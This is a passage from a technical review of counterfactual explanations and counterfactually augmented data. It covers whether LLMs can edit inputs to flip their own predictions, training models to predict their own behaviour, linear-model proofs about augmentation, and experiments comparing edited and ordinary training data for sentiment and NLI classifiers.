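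Llama 3.3 showed the same trade-off with all twenty versions of each prompt and under three other measures of distance. The paper says the check on distance used the house data, but the figures for the original measure are identical to Llama 3.3's income results, so the check probably used the income data.

The remaining possible explanation is that LLMs are poor at predicting their own answers. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before giving its house edits. The reasoning compared distances correctly, but it often described the decision boundary as if it belonged to another model, and it never addressed how DeepSeek-R1 itself would label the edited house. The researchers then gave the model a six-step plan that included predicting its own answer for at least five candidates. Validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and the predictions were often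 wrong. The researchers suggest that this isn't surprising, since standard training never rewards an LLM for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

A user who needs the exact point where the model's answer changes can find it by repeating the original question with different values. If only age varies and the answer changes only once, a binary search over 80 ages takes about seven questions. A self-generated counterfactual is more convenient, but it is a guess that someone still has to check.

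### The same request with ordinary text

A review can't be changed in small steps the way an age can, so even a one-word edit may go well past the model's decision boundary. Mayne and colleagues expect real data to be harder for LLMs because it has more features, but the evidence from text suggests that flipping the answer with a small edit may be easier.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested self-generated counterfactuals on several kinds of text. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, summarise their result as a high success rate on classification tasks with only a few labels. This agrees with what Mayne and colleagues found for the open prompt. Both groups found that changing the temperature, which controls how random an LLM's output is, made little difference.

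In a September 2026 study, Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and SNLI pairs as entailment or not. Each model then edited the text to change the label it had given, and labelled the edited version. The table shows flip rates and closeness for some of the models with the basic prompt.

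| Model | Film reviews | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3% / 0.50 | 22% / 0.75 |
| Llama 8B | 80% / 0.70 | 65% / 0.76 |
| Llama 70B | 82% / 0.88 | 87% / 0.78 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17% / 0.61 | 53% / 0.76 |
| Qwen 7B | 65% / 0.73 | 80% / 0.79 |
| Qwen 32B | 92% / 0.74 | 95% / 0.73 |
| Qwen 72B | 94% / 0.78 | 94% / 0.77 |

Across all models and prompts, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues saw no such pattern, but their smallest model had 27 billion parameters. Most of the gains in Kalyvas and colleagues' results occur below that size, and Qwen's results hardly change between 32 billion and 72 billion parameters.

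This basic prompt also asked for minimal changes, yet Llama 70B still flipped more than 80% of its own predictions. The similar Llama 3.3 flipped between 10% and 25% on tables with Mayne and colleagues' minimal prompt. The wording may explain some of this gap, since Mayne and colleagues asked for an edit just large enough to change the prediction, but the kind of input probably matters too. One example in Kalyvas and colleagues' prompts turns a "dull, predictable" film that "failed to engage the audience" into an "engaging, enjoyable" and "pleasantly surprising" one. Changing one or two of these phrases might have been enough, so even a closeness of 0.88 can't rule out the overshooting that Mayne and colleagues measured.

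### A flip that needs no self-knowledge

A high flip rate also doesn't show that an LLM can identify the reasons for its label, because, as with separate classifiers, it can flip a correct label just by reversing the review's meaning. The small models' low flip rates are just as ambiguous, because a model that labels nearly every review positive will rarely flip its label, however good its edits are.

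Kalyvas and colleagues also measured the share of edits that fell on words people had marked as evidence for the correct label. For film reviews, averaged over the prompts, this share rose from 33% for the smallest Llama model to 50% for the largest, and from 30% to 59% for Qwen. They take this as a sign that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own decisions. The increase fits the simpler explanation equally well, because a model that edits whatever a person would consider important will also score higher.

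A better test would compare each LLM's edits with those of another LLM. If Llama's edits flip Llama's predictions more often than Qwen's edits of the same texts do, Llama may be using information about how it classifies text. Texts that the LLM mislabels would be especially useful, because an edit that reverses the correct label is then unlikely to flip the LLM's prediction.

Kalyvas and colleagues also tried two other prompts. Keeping the original prediction in the conversation gave the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 comparisons. Asking the model to list the important words first, as in FIZLE's two-step prompt, usually produced smaller edits that matched people's evidence better. They report that it also made the edits less faithful, but the flip rate was higher than with the basic prompt in 11 cases and lower in nine. The nine included the three largest Qwen models on both tasks, so the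 claim seems justified for those models but not in general.

Tan and colleagues used self-generated counterfactuals to help an LLM name the words behind its decision. In one version, the LLM wrote a counterfactual, labeled it, and compared it with the original before choosing the most important words. The researchers then masked those words and asked the same LLM to fill the gaps so that the sentiment reversed. They scored the choice of words by the share of texts whose label changed.

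With Llama 3 70B and two words per sentence, this raised the score on SST-2 from 0.82 to 0.90. With GPT-4o and five words per IMDB review, the score rose only from 0.68 to 0.70. Each result comes from 100 texts, so the second difference amounts to two reviews. The score is also doubtful because an LLM can often reverse a short sentence by changing words that had little to do with the original label. In "I loved this film", an LLM could replace "film" with "film's mercifully early ending". Tan and colleagues did not test randomly chosen words, which would have shown how much of the score comes from such reversals.

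### Claims tested by editing the prompt

Researchers have also used counterfactual tests beyond classification. In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* described CHIVE, a program that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary LLM conversations and tests possible causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was asked to explain code containing a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were called "a" and "b". Both versions of the code did the same thing, so the original names must have caused the extra errors.

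For each behaviour, an investigating LLM runs about 10 to 15 such experiments. The researchers turn some of them into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard the rest.

The gap between the two thresholds makes the labels more reliable. When a behaviour occurs about half the time, the difference between two samples of 30 responses has a standard error of about 13 points, so a change of 50 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. The false claims are also not easy to dismiss, because each was plausible enough for the investigating LLM to test.

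The researchers then gave other LLMs a conversation and a claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5. They also gave the LLMs access to tools that read Gemma's activations, the numbers inside its network as it processes text. An activation oracle answers questions about these numbers, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labelled features. These are the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma:

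| What the LLM could use | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

The LLMs could tell true claims from false ones fairly well from the conversation alone, but not well enough to replace the experiment. Opus 4.8 misjudged about a quarter of the true claims and about a quarter of the false ones. None of the tools helped, and two of them made Gemini much worse at the task.

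The tools' output often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The natural-language autoencoder's output did so for only three of 479 true claims. Its descriptions could also mislead the predicting LLM. In one conversation, Gemma had to choose a Twitch channel and picked "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers. Given these descriptions, the predicting LLM's probability that changing the default would affect the choice fell from 0.56 to 0.32, although the change did stop Gemma from picking "xqc".

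These results apply to behaviours with a fairly clear cause. The researchers cut 4,433 claims to 1,294 by removing those with vague causes, results they couldn't reproduce, or edits that changed several things at once. They also balanced the numbers of true and false claims. The tools still showed no benefit when the researchers repeated the comparison without these filters. Nobody knows the highest possible score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment.

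### Training an LLM to predict itself

Mayne and colleagues had suggested that LLMs predict their own behaviour badly because their training doesn't reward accurate self-prediction. Training on CHIVE's claims can add that reward. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on tens of thousands of claims about each model's own behaviour, with the measured result as the correct answer. On new claims, both came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversations.

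The training also helped with a task it had not covered. The LLMs judged disputes from a Reddit forum after the user had given an opinion, then predicted whether their answer would have changed without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted a change every time. Afterwards, it predicted a change in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. Qwen3.5-397B never predicted a change before training, and afterwards it did so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

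An LLM's predictions could improve because it learns to use internal information about itself, or only because it learns facts about its behaviour that any other model could learn too. To separate these explanations, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, and then did the same with claims about Llama. If an LLM had special access to its own reasons, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, but in both cases the other model did just as well.

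An earlier study by Li and colleagues, using the same two LLMs, did find an advantage for self-prediction when the only possible cause was a hint planted in the prompt. *Would this change your answer?* suggests that such effects may be fragile, or that an LLM needs more training data to show them across a wider range of behaviours.

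## Formal analysis of training on counterfactual pairs

Suppose a training set has ten reviews of horror films, eight negative and two positive. If an editor reverses the sentiment of each one and the training set includes both versions, it then has ten negative and ten positive horror reviews. The word "horror" no longer predicts the label, and the editor didn't need to know the word was a problem. This is the main argument for counterfactually augmented data (CAD).

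The same argument applies to every other word the editor leaves unchanged, including useful ones. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give an NLI example in which the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis is "The two children near the lady are eating something". Changing either "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three" produces a contradiction. If editors only ever change the verbs, the number words will seem as irrelevant as "horror".

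### A model with robust and spurious features

Joshi and He make this precise by replacing texts with vectors of numbers. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and each text has robust features $x_r$ and spurious features $x_s$:

$$x_r\mid y\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu_r,\sigma_r^2I),\qquad x_s\mid y\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu_s,\sigma_s^2I).$$

Robust and spurious features both vary around a mean that changes sign with the label, and they vary independently given the label. In new data, the robust features keep their relation to the label, but the spurious ones may not.

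The classifier is linear. With unlimited training data, least squares gives it the weights

$$\hat w=\mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[xy].$$

This formula treats robust and spurious features alike. Take one robust and one spurious number, each with a mean of 1 for positive texts, −1 for negative texts and a variance of 1. The average square of each is 2 and their average product is 1, so the weights satisfy

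$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\hat w=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat w=\left(\tfrac13,\tfrac13\right).$$

A classifier that did not use the spurious number would have the weights (1/2, 0), which Joshi and He treat as ideal. On data like the training data, this ideal classifier is less accurate than the ordinary one (84.1% compared with 92.1%), because the spurious number helps predict the label there. The ordinary classifier's accuracy drops to 76.0% if the spurious number becomes unrelated to the label, and to 50% if the relation reverses. The ideal classifier's accuracy stays at 84.1% in both cases.

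### Editing every robust feature

In this model, a label-flipping edit moves the robust features to the other class's mean. It subtracts $2\mu_r$ from a positive text, adds it to a negative one, and leaves $x_s$ unchanged. This shift maximises the likelihood of the edited features given the new label, so it produces a typical text of the other class. Joshi and He describe it as the shift that makes the new label most probable, but that probability keeps rising the further the edit goes.

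The proof that these edits work comes down to two cancellations. In the original texts, the average of $x_sy$ is $\mu_s$. In the edited texts, $x_s$ is the same but y has the opposite sign, so the average is $-\mu_s$, and the two add up to zero. The average product of the robust and spurious features also cancels, because the edit reverses the mean of one and not the other. In the example with two numbers, this leaves

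$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}\hat w_c=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat w_c=\left(\tfrac12,0\right),$$

which are the ideal weights. With more features the result is $\hat w_c=[\Sigma_r^{-1}\mu_r,\,0]$, where $\Sigma_r=\mathbb{E}[x_rx_r^{\top}]$.

The second cancellation depends on the size of the edit. If each edit goes only three quarters of the way to the other mean, the weights become 0.47 and −0.06. The slightly negative weight does much less harm than the original 1/3. In theory, though, edits should produce a typical text of the other class, which conflicts with annotators' instructions to change as little as possible.

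### Leaving a robust feature alone

Now divide the robust features into $x_{r1}$, which the editor changes, and $x_{r2}$, which the editor leaves alone. In the edited texts, $x_{r2}$ keeps its value while the label reverses, exactly as $x_s$ does, so least squares gives it a weight of zero too. If all variances are 1, the weights are

$$\hat w_{\text{inc}}=\left[\frac{\mu_{r1}}{1+a},\,0,\,0\right],\qquad a=\lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2.$$

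Joshi and He's Proposition 1 compares this classifier with one trained without edited texts. A classifier's error is the mean squared difference between its output and the ideal classifier's, on test data where the spurious features are pure noise. The vectors $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ both have length 1, so $a$ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the robust signal the editor changes.

Without augmentation, the weights are $\mu_r/3$ and $\mu_s/3$. They differ from the ideal weights by $\mu_r/6$ on the robust features and $\mu_s/3$ on the spurious ones, which gives an error of

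$$\frac{1}{36}(1+1)+\frac19=\frac16.$$

With partial edits, the error is the mean square of the ideal output, minus twice the average product of the two outputs, plus the mean square of the partial classifier's output:

$$\frac12-\frac{2a}{1+a}+\frac{a}{1+a}=\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}.$$

This is greater than 1/6 when a is below 0.5, so partial editing is worse than no editing if the editor misses more than half of the robust signal.

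The paper gives a different threshold, $(1+\sqrt{13})/6$, or about 0.767, because the proof in its appendix has a as the middle term instead of 2a/(1+a). The proof sets the average product of the edited and unedited robust features to zero. These features are independent given the label, but both depend on it, so their average product across all texts is $\mu_{r2}\mu_{r1}^{\top}$. The table compares the two formulas and includes the partial classifier's accuracy on the same test data.

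| Share of signal edited (a) | Error, corrected | Error, as published | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.300 | 0.450 | 69.1% |
| 0.50 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 76.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.071 | 0.179 | 80.7% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 84.1% |

The classifier trained without augmentation has an error of 0.167 and an accuracy of 76.0%, so accuracy gives the same threshold of 0.5. With the correction, partial editing can still be worse than none, which is the proposition's main point, but editors have to miss more for this to happen.

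The threshold also depends on the test data. If the relation between the spurious features and the label is reversed there, partial editing outperforms training without augmentation for any a above zero, because the classifier without augmentation performs at chance. If the relation stays the same, even complete editing does worse than no augmentation.

Varied edits raise accuracy a great deal in Joshi and He's model, though they don't work out this case themselves. Suppose there are two equally informative robust features. If every editor changes the same one, a is 0.5 and accuracy is 76.0%. If half the edits change one feature and half change the other, accuracy rises to 83.4%, almost the ideal, even though no single edit changes both. This supports their call for more diverse edits, which they also base on experiments with SNLI and BoolQ.

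### Noise in causal and non-causal features

In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) first ask why a classifier would use a spurious feature. In their causal model, the text determines the label, as when an annotator reads a review and labels it. A background variable affects both the opinion words and the genre words, but only the opinion words affect the label. Linear regression then gives the genre words no weight, because the opinion words already contain everything relevant to the label.

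That changes if the regression sees the opinion words imperfectly. Let every coefficient and variance in the model be 1, and add noise with variance v to the causal feature. The weights become

$$\beta_{\text{causal}}=\frac{3}{3+2v},\qquad \beta_{\text{non-causal}}=\frac{v}{3+2v}.$$

With no noise, the weights on the causal feature and genre are 1 and 0. When v is 1, they are 0.6 and 0.2, because genre now helps predict the information that the noise has hidden. Adding the same amount of noise to genre shifts the weights back towards the causal feature, to 0.625 and 0.125. Kaushik and colleagues argue that the imperfect representations a network learns from limited data have a similar effect, although text isn't noisy in this sense.

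In their other model, the reviewer's sentiment causes the words, as in Joshi and He's setup. Genre then gets some weight even without noise, because the opinion words don't fully reveal the sentiment. In both models, label-flipping edits break the link between genre and the label.

Under this analysis, if the words that human editors change are like the causal feature, replacing them with random words in the training data should make a classifier depend on the remaining words and do badly on out-of-distribution data. Replacing the unedited words should harm out-of-distribution performance less, and might even improve it. Kaushik and colleagues tested both predictions on the original IMDB reviews from the earlier Mechanical Turk study. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. Guessing would score 50% on the three out-of-distribution datasets.

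| Classifier and words replaced in training | IMDB | Amazon | Yelp | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, none | 87.8 | 73.2 | 79.9 | 62.5 |
| SVM, all edited words | 76.7 | 46.5 | 51.5 | 50.1 |
| SVM, all unedited words | 78.0 | 76.9 | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| BERT, none | 87.4 | 76.2 | 83.7 | 76.4 |
| BERT, all edited words | 69.0 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 52.6 |
| BERT, 30% of unedited words | 86.9 | 79.2 | 85.1 | 75.8 |
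| BERT, all unedited words | 71.3 | 61.8 | 70.1 | 58.7 |

As the theory predicts, replacing the unedited words with noise raises the SVM's accuracy on all three outside datasets, while replacing the edited words with noise lowers it to about chance.

BERT's results fit the analysis less well. Its accuracy on Amazon and Yelp improves only when noise replaces 10% to 30% of the unedited words, and more noise lowers it well below its starting level. The unedited words may include robust features that BERT needs, which would support Joshi and He's concern. Or BERT, which was trained on ordinary prose, may perform poorly on text that is mostly random words. Noise in the edited words lowers accuracy on Yelp more than noise in the unedited words (31 points compared with 14), but the losses on IMDB are similar.

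In the NLI version of the test, adding noise to the words that people had not marked as relevant never improved BERT's accuracy on MNLI, another NLI dataset. Accuracy fell from 75.6% to 70.8% with noise in the unmarked words, and to 53.3% with noise in the marked words. Kaushik and colleagues used only pairs with at least ten marked words, so many pairs had more marked words than unmarked ones, which exaggerates the difference.

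Choosing the words automatically gave different results. With a gradient-based method, replacing all the chosen words lowered BERT's accuracy on Yelp by one point, while replacing all the others lowered it by 31 points. Kaushik and colleagues take such results as a sign that human editors identify something these methods miss. They also call their analysis speculative and note that a spurious feature can still help predict labels in new data. For example, a link between genre and sentiment in book reviews may also hold for audiobooks.

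### Changing the spurious feature instead

An editor can also change the spurious feature and keep the label. In Joshi and He's model, moving $x_s$ to the other class's mean without changing $y$ also gives the ideal weights, and it does not suppress $x_{r2}$. But because these label-preserving pairs suppress only the features the editor changes, the classifier can still rely on a spurious feature that nobody has thought of. Label-flipping pairs suppress such a feature if the editor leaves it alone, but they also suppress any robust features left unedited.

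*On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (2023) has a related result for images. Intervening on the causal feature, the confounding features, or both reduces the mutual information between them to zero, so neither helps predict the other.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, ask when a classifier should ignore a feature completely. Let Z be something that shouldn't matter, such as a film's genre, and let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

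$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all }z,z'.$$

Ordinary datasets contain only one version of each text, so nobody can check this directly. But invariance leaves a pattern in ordinary data, and the pattern depends on what causes what:

- If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes the review, predictions must be independent of Z among texts with the same correct label.
- If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful, and a shared background cause links Z to the label, predictions must be independent of Z overall.

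If 70% of romances and 30% of horror films get positive reviews, a perfectly accurate sentiment classifier would satisfy the first condition but not the second, because it would predict "positive" more often for romances. Forcing it to satisfy the second would make it mislabel some reviews.

Veitch and colleagues trained BERT classifiers with a penalty for violating one of the two conditions. One task was to predict from an Amazon review whether the product was clothing. In this task the label causes the text, and sentiment should not affect the prediction. Penalising violations of the wrong condition made the predictions more sensitive to swaps of sentiment adjectives. The right condition is necessary for invariance but not sufficient.

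Under certain conditions, the invariant classifier that does best on the training data is also the best invariant classifier for new data. The causal structure and the label proportions must stay the same, and only the background causes or the selection of texts may change.

But a classifier that isn't invariant can do even better. Suppose a review's only clue is the word "hilarious", which reviewers use if and only if a film is both good and a comedy. Turning the comedy into a horror film would remove the word, so an invariant classifier has to ignore it and guess. Yet "hilarious" always means that the film is good, whatever the mix of genres. Veitch and colleagues prove that invariance gives the best worst-case performance if no value of Z completely determines the label and the association is purely spurious, meaning that the parts of the text affected by Z add nothing useful about the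 label once Z is known. They also warn that their method discards too much information when Z shares a cause with the useful part of the text.

### When the editor guesses the context

To edit a spurious feature correctly, an editor must know how it affected the text, but often has to guess. *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro, 2022) studies label-preserving edits by a "context-guessing machine", the paper's term for any person or program that assumes the most likely explanation of a text before editing it.

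In their example, the label is whether a product review is helpful, and the spurious feature is whether the reviewer likes the product. Nine in ten reviewers are straightforward and the rest are sarcastic.

| Reviewer | Likes the product | Dislikes the product |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | Positive tone | Negative tone |
| Sarcastic | Neutral tone | Positive tone |

An editor reads a helpful review with a positive tone and assumes that the reviewer likes the product, which is right 90% of the time. To show what the reviewer would have written if they disliked it, the editor writes a negative version and keeps the label "helpful". The classifier learns to treat positive and negative tones alike. But the reviewer might be sarcastic, disliking the product and writing in a neutral tone only if they had liked it. The editor never writes that neutral version, so the classifier can still treat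 neutral reviews differently.

Mouli and colleagues prove that guessing never imposes more invariance than considering every context, and sometimes imposes less. In their counterexample, the input is X = Z + 2U, where Z is the spurious feature (1 or −1) and U is an unseen background variable (−1, 0 or 1). Full invariance requires the same output for all four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3. Guessing links 1 with 3 and −1 with −3, but never links the two pairs to each other.

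Their remedy is to give annotators several plausible contexts for each text, or to sample contexts according to their probability. Hiring more annotators wouldn't be enough if they all made the same likely guess. In the example, the gap affects few training texts, but it would matter more on a website where sarcasm is common.

### Assumptions that real text breaks

The linear models add up separate features, but a word's meaning can depend on the words around it. "Good" supports a positive label unless "not" comes before it, and "three" contradicts an NLI premise only if the premise implies a different number. An editor therefore can't always change one feature without changing others.

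Another assumption in the models is that editors change only robust features. But the Mechanical Turk workers often changed neutral words such as "film" too, and BERT could usually distinguish the rewritten reviews from the originals. Unlike a linear classifier, a network that can do this could link "horror" with negative labels in the originals and positive labels in the rewrites. "Horror" would then have no overall correlation with the label in the training data, but the network would still rely on it when classifying ordinary reviews.

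Least squares with unlimited data is also a poor description of BERT, which is pretrained on a large amount of text and then fine-tuned on a few thousand reviews. BERT may already represent robust features that the edits don't cover. Partial editing could then do less harm than the formula predicts, or training on the edits could make BERT stop using those features.

The quantity a is the hardest to apply in practice. In the model it's the squared length of a known vector, but nobody can list all the robust features of a film review or measure what share of them the editors changed. Researchers therefore can't use the threshold of 0.5 to predict whether a particular set of edited reviews will help.

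## Training experiments with human-written counterfactuals

To find out whether human edits help, researchers train classifiers with and without them and compare accuracy on out-of-distribution data. More training data of almost any kind tends to help, so the fairest test keeps the total fixed and replaces some of the ordinary texts with edits. With the total fixed, edits usually improve sentiment classifiers, but in most tests they do not improve NLI classifiers.

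### Edited reviews against more reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained five types of classifier on 1,707 film reviews plus one human rewrite of each, and trained the same types on about 3,400 original reviews. They tested both versions on Amazon reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. In the table, ELMo is a network built on pretrained word representations that predate BERT. Each cell shows percentage accuracy after training with the rewrites, then without them.

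| Classifier | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 77.1 / 74.7 | 66.5 / 61.2 | 87.6 / 81.8 |
| Naive Bayes | 82.6 / 66.9 | 73.9 / 64.6 | 89.6 / 77.5 |
| Bi-LSTM | 82.7 / 65.9 | 68.7 / 55.3 | 86.2 / 78.0 |
| ELMo | 78.4 / 79.1 | 70.0 / 69.5 | 87.2 / 82.0 |
| BERT | 85.1 / 80.0 | 82.9 / 79.3 | 89.4 / 85.3 |

The rewrites helped in 14 of the 15 comparisons, all except ELMo on Amazon. With the rewrites, words such as "romantic" and "horror" also stopped predicting the label in the SVM, as expected from the theory.

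Including the rewrites in training lowered BERT's accuracy on ordinary IMDB reviews slightly, from 90.2% to 88.5%, and raised its accuracy on revised reviews from 86.1% to 95.1%. When Kaushik and colleagues added the 1,707 rewrites to a larger set of 19,000 originals, BERT's accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 93.2%, and its accuracy on revised ones rose from 88.3% to 93.9%. Naive Bayes still did poorly on revised reviews, going from 42.8% to 48.4%. It relies on word counts, and 1,707 rewrites are too few to cancel the associations it learns from thousands of unpaired reviews.

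Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test in *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, using the same film reviews but different tweets. They scored classifiers by macro F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each label and then averages those scores. On the tweets, training with the rewrites raised logistic regression's score from 0.58 to 0.74, but BERT's only from 0.83 to 0.85.

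These experiments compare training sets with the same number of texts, although each rewrite cost $0.65 and an ordinary IMDB review comes with a star rating that supplies its label. The results therefore show that a rewrite is more useful for training than one additional review, but not that it is more useful than all the reviews a developer could collect for the same money.

### Inference: the same test without the gain

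For NLI, Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on about 1,670 original SNLI pairs plus 6,660 edited ones, and compared it with BERT trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The model trained with the edits was much more accurate on pairs with a revised premise (64.6% against 44.6%) and somewhat more accurate on pairs with a revised hypothesis (69.6% against 66.1%), but less accurate on ordinary SNLI pairs (73.5% against 77.8%). All the test pairs came from SNLI or from the same workers' edits of it, so the experiment did not show whether the edits would help with inference on other datasets.

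Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether training on augmented SNLI data improves performance on MNLI, whose premises come from ten sources of text rather than from SNLI's scene descriptions. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 augmented pairs, on five different samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the original pairs alone, running 20 versions with varied settings for each training set. Models trained on the augmented data did better than those trained on the smaller set of original pairs, but no better than those trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

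Joshi and He found that the effect of training on counterfactually augmented data instead of ordinary SNLI pairs depends on the model. BERT scored 60.2% on MNLI with the augmented data and 59.7% with the ordinary pairs, a difference too small to show which is better. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on far more text, scored 70.0% with the augmented data and 73.8% with the ordinary pairs.

A later paper, *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), reports instead that augmented data generally beat the same amount of ordinary data, with the Bi-LSTM on NLI as the only exception. But its augmented RoBERTa scored 71.0% on MNLI, close to Joshi and He's 70.0%, so the disagreement must be mostly about how well RoBERTa does with ordinary pairs. The negative result seems better supported, because Fan and colleagues chose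 which saved version of each network to test by its results on the training set, whereas Huang and colleagues used separate validation data and many more runs.

Whether the edits appear to help can also depend on the training set used for comparison. In the study by Fan and colleagues, RoBERTa scored 67.9% on MNLI after training on the original pairs alone, and adding the edits appears to raise that score by three points. Almost the same augmented classifier appears four points worse than one trained on Joshi and He's ordinary pairs.

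One likely reason the edits add so little is that an edited text repeats most of its original, so it brings in less new language. Huang and colleagues counted 42,500 different four-word sequences in the augmented data and 60,200 in the ordinary data.

The other reason is that shortcuts learned from SNLI may still work on the test set, MNLI. The edits do weaken SNLI's best-known shortcut, because the same hypothesis now appears with different labels. A Bi-LSTM that saw only hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on ordinary pairs and 44.0% after training on the augmented set. But crowdworkers wrote MNLI's hypotheses under a similar procedure, and probably with some of the same habits, so a classifier that relies on those habits may lose little accuracy there. In the linear model too, training on ordinary data works better when a spurious feature keeps its relation to the label.

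### What an edit has to cost

If an edited example is about as useful for training as a new one, editing is the better choice when it costs less. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, tested this with BoolQ's yes-no questions. Crowdworkers changed up to four words of a question to reverse its answer, and tried to write versions on which a RoBERTa model would have low confidence. This produced 17,000 questions based on 4,000 originals.

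Let a new question cost 1 unit and an edit cost r. A set of c questions, made up of one original and c − 1 edits, then costs 1 + (c − 1)r, and a budget of b buys C such sets:

$$b=\big(1+(c-1)\,r\big)\times C.$$

Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edit and assumed that a new question would cost about $0.60, so the cost ratio r is about 0.33. At that ratio, a budget that would buy 1,500 new questions buys 750 sets of four, or 3,000 questions. If edits cost as much as new questions, the same budget buys only 375 sets, or 1,500 questions.

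They trained RoBERTa on the data each budget would buy and tested it on BoolQ, BoolQ's contrast set, and yes-no questions from MultiRC, another reading dataset. When an edit cost 0.33 times as much as a new question, they reported that using edits improved results by about 10% on the contrast set and 5% on MultiRC. Edits were still the better purchase at a ratio of 0.6. At equal cost, replacing new questions with edits made no difference on two of the three test sets.

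So the gain came mainly from having more questions. The gain is also less certain for MultiRC than for the contrast set, because the MultiRC test had only 260 questions and a difference of 5% is 13 of them. The contrast set consists of small edits, which favors a model trained on small edits.

Researchers disagree about whether edits are cheaper than new examples. The $0.60 is an estimate, because Khashabi and colleagues didn't know what BoolQ's questions had cost. Huang and colleagues, citing work by Bowman and others, say that workers take about as long to edit an NLI example as to write a new one. If so, they see no obvious value in paying for edits as training data under current procedures. Where new examples are scarce, such as in a language with few texts, Khashabi and colleagues suggest that edits can stand in for examples that nobody could collect at any price.

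### Practice on one kind of edit

Joshi and He suspected that the edits don't help more because they change too few of the features that matter. They used rules to sort the SNLI edits by type. A lexical edit swaps a few words for others of the same part of speech, such as "running" for "swimming". An insertion only adds words, and a phrase edit replaces a short phrase. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of a single type, or on 1,400 ordinary pairs, and tested each model on edits of each type. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

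| Training data | Lexical | Insertion | Phrase | Number words | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on lexical edits improved accuracy on lexical edits and reduced it on every other type. Training on insertions improved accuracy on insertions and deletions but reduced it by 14 points on negation. The linear model predicts such losses when editors leave a robust feature unchanged. Training on phrase edits transferred better to other types, perhaps because replacing a phrase can change almost anything, but it was slightly less accurate on new phrase edits than training on ordinary pairs.

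Part of the damage may come from the labels rather than the words. Adding a detail often makes a hypothesis neutral, and adding "not" often makes it a contradiction, so a model trained only on insertions may learn to favor those labels.

The same experiment on BoolQ gave milder results. Joshi and He replaced 683 of 9,427 ordinary questions with edited ones, so most of the training data remained ordinary. Training with lexical edits raised accuracy on all five edit types tested, by 2 to 12 points. Training with negation edits raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9% but lowered it by 2 to 3 points on lexical and phrase edits. A model can evidently learn other features from the ordinary questions more easily when edits make up a small share of the training data.

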